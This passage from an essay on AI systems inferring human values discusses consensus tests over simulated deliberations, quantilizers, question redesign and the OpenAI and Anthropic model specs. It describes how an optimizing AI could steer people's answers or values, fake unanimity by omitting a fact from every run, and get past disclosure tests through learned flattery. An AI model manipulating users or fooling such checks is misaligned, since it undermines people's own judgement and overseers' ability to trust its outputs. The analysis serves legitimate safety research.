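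This objection applies to a designer who discards choices as mistakes, but not to P*, because Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by what people choose and make no claim about an inner self. Sugden prefers to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people, which for an assistant would mean keeping both the cake and the fruit available. That is a sensible default where possible, but some decisions rule out the alternative, such as a city's decision to drain a marsh.

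### Repeating the procedure under different conditions

Suppose a city asks an AI to work out whether residents, after reflection, would want to protect a marsh or build 300 homes on it. The AI could simulate the residents' deliberations hundreds of times, varying the wording and which side's advocate speaks first. The table gives invented results for 100 runs in each condition.

| Question | Runs favouring protection, marsh's advocate first | Runs favouring protection, homes' advocate first |
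| --- | --- | --- |
| "Should the city keep or lose the marsh?" | 90 | 80 |
| "Should the city build or give up 300 homes?" | 70 | 20 |

The share of runs favouring protection ranges from 20% to 90% across the four conditions, so someone who could pick the condition could make support look weak or strong. Reporting only the 65% average would conceal this and suggest moderate support. The designers might therefore require at least 75% agreement on the same answer in every condition. These runs would fail that test, and the AI would hand the question back to the city, much as coherent extrapolated volition leaves a question open when there is too much spread.

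This safeguard covers attacks on reflection, and also attacks on evidence when the runs use different frames. The experiments on order effects support it indirectly, because they show that the conditions it varies can affect even professional philosophers' judgments. They didn't test whether stopping on disagreement prevents steering. Someone also has to choose the 75% threshold, and almost any result would pass a threshold of 15% for each side.

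Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If 300 runs produce no dissent, the designers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs would dissent, but only if future runs come from the same mix of conditions. An optimizer can produce perfect agreement by leaving the same fact out of every run. If its objective favors building the homes, it will push every run towards that outcome, so successful steering would also produce unanimity.

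Using different systems helps only if their faults are different. Suppose each of five systems has a 10% chance of being biased towards homes. If their biases are independent, the chance that all five are biased is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they are copies of one system, the chance is still 10%. For five systems from different companies, it would be somewhere in between, since companies train on much of the same text.

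A better test might give each side its own advocate and reward the advocates for finding conditions that reverse the result. An advocate for the marsh would then have a reason to look for the missing fact. The test works less well if one advocate is much more capable than the other, or if both come from the optimizer that ran the deliberations.

Stopping also favors one side. If the marsh stays as it is until the city reaches a decision, anyone who wants to protect it can win by causing a disagreement in one of the four conditions. The designers could set a deadline and a fair default, but they would then be settling part of the question themselves.

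### Limiting the search

An optimizer that considers every possible message is more likely to find the one that works on Fred. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, limits on search rely on the idea that a system needs more optimization to find a way to cheat than to find the intended behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of a heap of apples, only one of which is rotten, to illustrate why a limit might help. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good apple, but someone who searches hard for the highest score on a flawed measure may find the rotten one.

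Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed quantilizers to use this fact. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a machine told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because nothing in its goal forbids it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human trader might take. It ranks these actions by how well they achieve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the best 10% when q = 0.1.

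If a human adviser is equally likely to write any of 10,000 replies, and ten of them are seriously manipulative, the adviser sends a manipulative reply 0.1% of the time. If those ten score highest, a maximizer always sends one of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 1,000 replies, so it sends a manipulative reply 1% of the time.

The general bound follows from the same arithmetic. If D(a) is the probability that the human takes action a, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that a does, which is never negative. Then:

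Quantilizer's expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (human's expected harm)/q

The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, but it is only useful if the human seldom does harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 replies contain a leading question. The top 1,000 could all be among them, so the quantilizer might ask a leading question every time. Quantilizers therefore protect people much better against rare disasters than against the common nudges that produce preference reversals.

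Small nudges can also add up over a conversation. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of options has about 3.3 bits of influence (log₂ 10) per pick. Ten separate picks give it 33 bits, more than the 21.8 needed to put ten considerations in any given order. The bound on the harm done by the whole conversation grows from 10 times the human level with one pick to 10¹⁰ times with ten. A designer can avoid this by ranking entire conversations and picking once, but would then need a good model of how humans conduct them.

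Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and the maximizer learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the maximizer on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. On the other two tasks, a car climbing a hill and a pinball game, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

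The theoretical guarantee applied to only one of the three tasks, Pinball. It requires a limit on how far the flawed goal can understate an action's true value. Carey proves that without a limit in either direction, plain imitation has the best guarantee. The quantilizers in the experiment also had to learn the base distribution from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, which introduced further errors.

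*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimization also restricts all of a system's planning and is unlikely to be worth the loss in performance. The paper is more positive about training a system only on short-term outcomes while people approve or reject its steps, and cites an experiment in which this prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step cheating. This method does not solve the clickbait problem, however, and it depends on the judgment of the people giving approval.

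Designers might also limit a system's information about human biases, although a system with viewing records may be able to infer them. A patient attacker can also get around a quantilizer by changing its base distribution. If the human advisers the quantilizer copies have spent a year learning what keeps customers talking, manipulation will no longer be rare among their replies.

### Changing how people are asked

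*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tries to make people's answers fit the preference model, whereas most work on irrational behaviour tries to adjust the model instead.

Researchers have studied how people compare short clips of behaviour. Someone might prefer the clip that collects more reward, which is the usual assumption, or the clip that shows better decisions. A clip of someone winning the lottery shows a high reward, but buying the ticket was a poor decision. A learner that assumes the wrong standard could conclude that people want to buy lottery tickets.

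Participants learned the points available in a game about a delivery vehicle, then compared pairs of routes. In the first experiment, 39 people saw how many points each route had collected, 43 saw how far it fell short of the best decisions, and 42 saw neither. People who saw either number gave answers that agreed with it more often, although nobody told them to use it. Showing these numbers wouldn't be possible in practice, since calculating them requires knowing what people value.

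The other methods, training people and changing the question, don't need that knowledge. Ten people trained in either standard, counting points or judging decisions, followed it much more closely than ten untrained people. When they moved to a new game with different points, training in counting points still worked, but training in judging decisions had no significant effect, apparently because the training tired them out. Changing only the question had smaller effects, though asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards counting points.

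Two of the interventions also had unwanted effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge routes by their expected results. The question instead moved them significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions. Training people to count points made their answers fit the model better, but learning from those answers produced worse results than learning from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward function from answers of that kind.

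After the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the design has a great advantage over most studies of preferences because the researchers knew what participants were trying to achieve. They could check that a new question changed how people expressed a goal without changing the goal itself.

Outside a game, that check is usually missing. Asking a smoker which evening has "better immediate outcomes" might help her answer more consistently, or it might make her forget that she wants to quit. If people construct preferences as they answer, the training could shape the preference itself. A redesigned question is easiest to defend if the designer chose it because it recovered known goals in tests, before seeing which conclusion it favoured on the real issue. An optimizer can steer people's answers by trying many wordings and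 keeping the one that best serves its objective, even if each wording looks neutral.

A machine can also ask for information it lacks. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee, sometimes passing near a laptop and sometimes far from it. Either she doesn't care about the distance or she was concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot treats the variation as a sign that it lacks information, tells her it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take the distance into account. In simulation and with a real robot arm, such questions helped it recover people's goals better than random questions did.

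This safeguard addresses attacks on the inference because it allows for more than one set of values that fits the record. But asking about the laptop draws her attention to it, and she may start avoiding it just because the robot mentioned it. Merker and colleagues also use a language model to list the features worth asking about, and an optimizer that controlled the list could keep the laptop off it.

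### Which changes in values are legitimate

None of these methods provides a rule for when an AI may change what someone wants. A ban on all influence would rule out both the tutor who interests a student in algebra and the app that converted Bob, so designers need a way to tell the two apart.

In a 2023 series of essays on what she calls the value change problem, Nora Ammann argues that AI could do harm by causing illegitimate changes in people's values, or by preventing legitimate ones by holding people to the values they have now. On her account, legitimacy depends mainly on the process behind a change, especially on whether the person can still direct it. A student learning to value algebra, for example, can ask why it matters, find it dull after all and quit. Someone whose video app is choosing videos to change him doesn't know this, and each video makes him less likely to question the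 next.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that instead of simply satisfying preferences, an AI should meet norms suited to its social role, which the people it affects could agree on. People expect a tutor to encourage an interest in algebra, and would probably agree that a video app should not recruit people to conspiracy theories. This standard gives an answer in Bob's case without deciding whether the old Bob or the new one has the true preferences.

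These philosophical arguments address a gap in the formal methods. Nobody can prove that a process standard will hold against a capable optimizer, and some examples give reason to doubt it. Carlsmith's altruist could freely read the novel that turns her into an egoist, with full notice and the right to stop at any page. A chatbot can leave someone free to question everything it says while choosing which true facts she hears. In the slide towards destroying all life that Armstrong describes, he decides on each step himself.

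A waiting period would make the process standard easier to test. An assistant could stop discussing an issue with someone for a month and then ask for her view again. In the experiment on political persuasion, more than half of GPT-4o's effect had faded after a month. Fading doesn't prove manipulation, because people forget good arguments too. The assistant may also have reinforced a lasting shift through other topics. But a month's delay would at least stop a system from treating an opinion it had just produced as a settled value.

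Role-based norms are vulnerable in a different way because people have to negotiate them. If citizens use AI assistants to think through what AI assistants should be allowed to do, an optimizer could influence the norms as well as the behaviour they govern. Settling the norms before a system is widely used would help, but it is too late to do that for chatbots.

### What developers tell their models

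OpenAI publishes rules on some of these questions in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It rewrote the document in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The first of the company's five listed values is faithfulness to human intent, and another is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

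*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on inferred values from the new Spec, about someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point out what she has overlooked and help her think again, but it may not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI argues that a model that privately works out what people "really" want replaces their judgement with its own.

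This safeguard in effect forbids a model from acting on a person's extrapolated volition without asking her. Because she has to agree first, an optimizer can't simply infer whatever values suit it and act on them. The safeguard protects her reflection less, because the model still chooses which overlooked consequences to mention.

The Spec also says how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what someone wants. In Mowshowitz's summary, models should adapt to this history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. This matters because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that a careless note about a user's opinion could lead her to defend a view she never held.

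Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. Under it, Claude should consider the goals behind a request and the person's long-term wellbeing, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own life. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may just want working code, unless they have said they want to learn to program. The constitution also includes a test for manipulation: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, something has probably gone wrong.

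Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier for an outsider to check, while good character might cover cases that nobody foresaw. Both companies rely on what people would endorse on reflection, which the model has to predict. Anthropic's disclosure test would catch deliberate manipulation, but not flattery that a model learned from users' ratings, because the model then has no hidden plan to reveal.

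The documents are evidence of what the companies intend. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully reflect the Spec (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases.

A hard case might be a user who is thinking of leaving a secure job to paint. The model could remind her of her pension, or of how often she has said she regrets not painting. Both reminders are true and relevant, and either would satisfy both companies' rules. An auditor would have to check conversations with many similar users to find out whether the model was steering her, for example by nearly always mentioning the pension.
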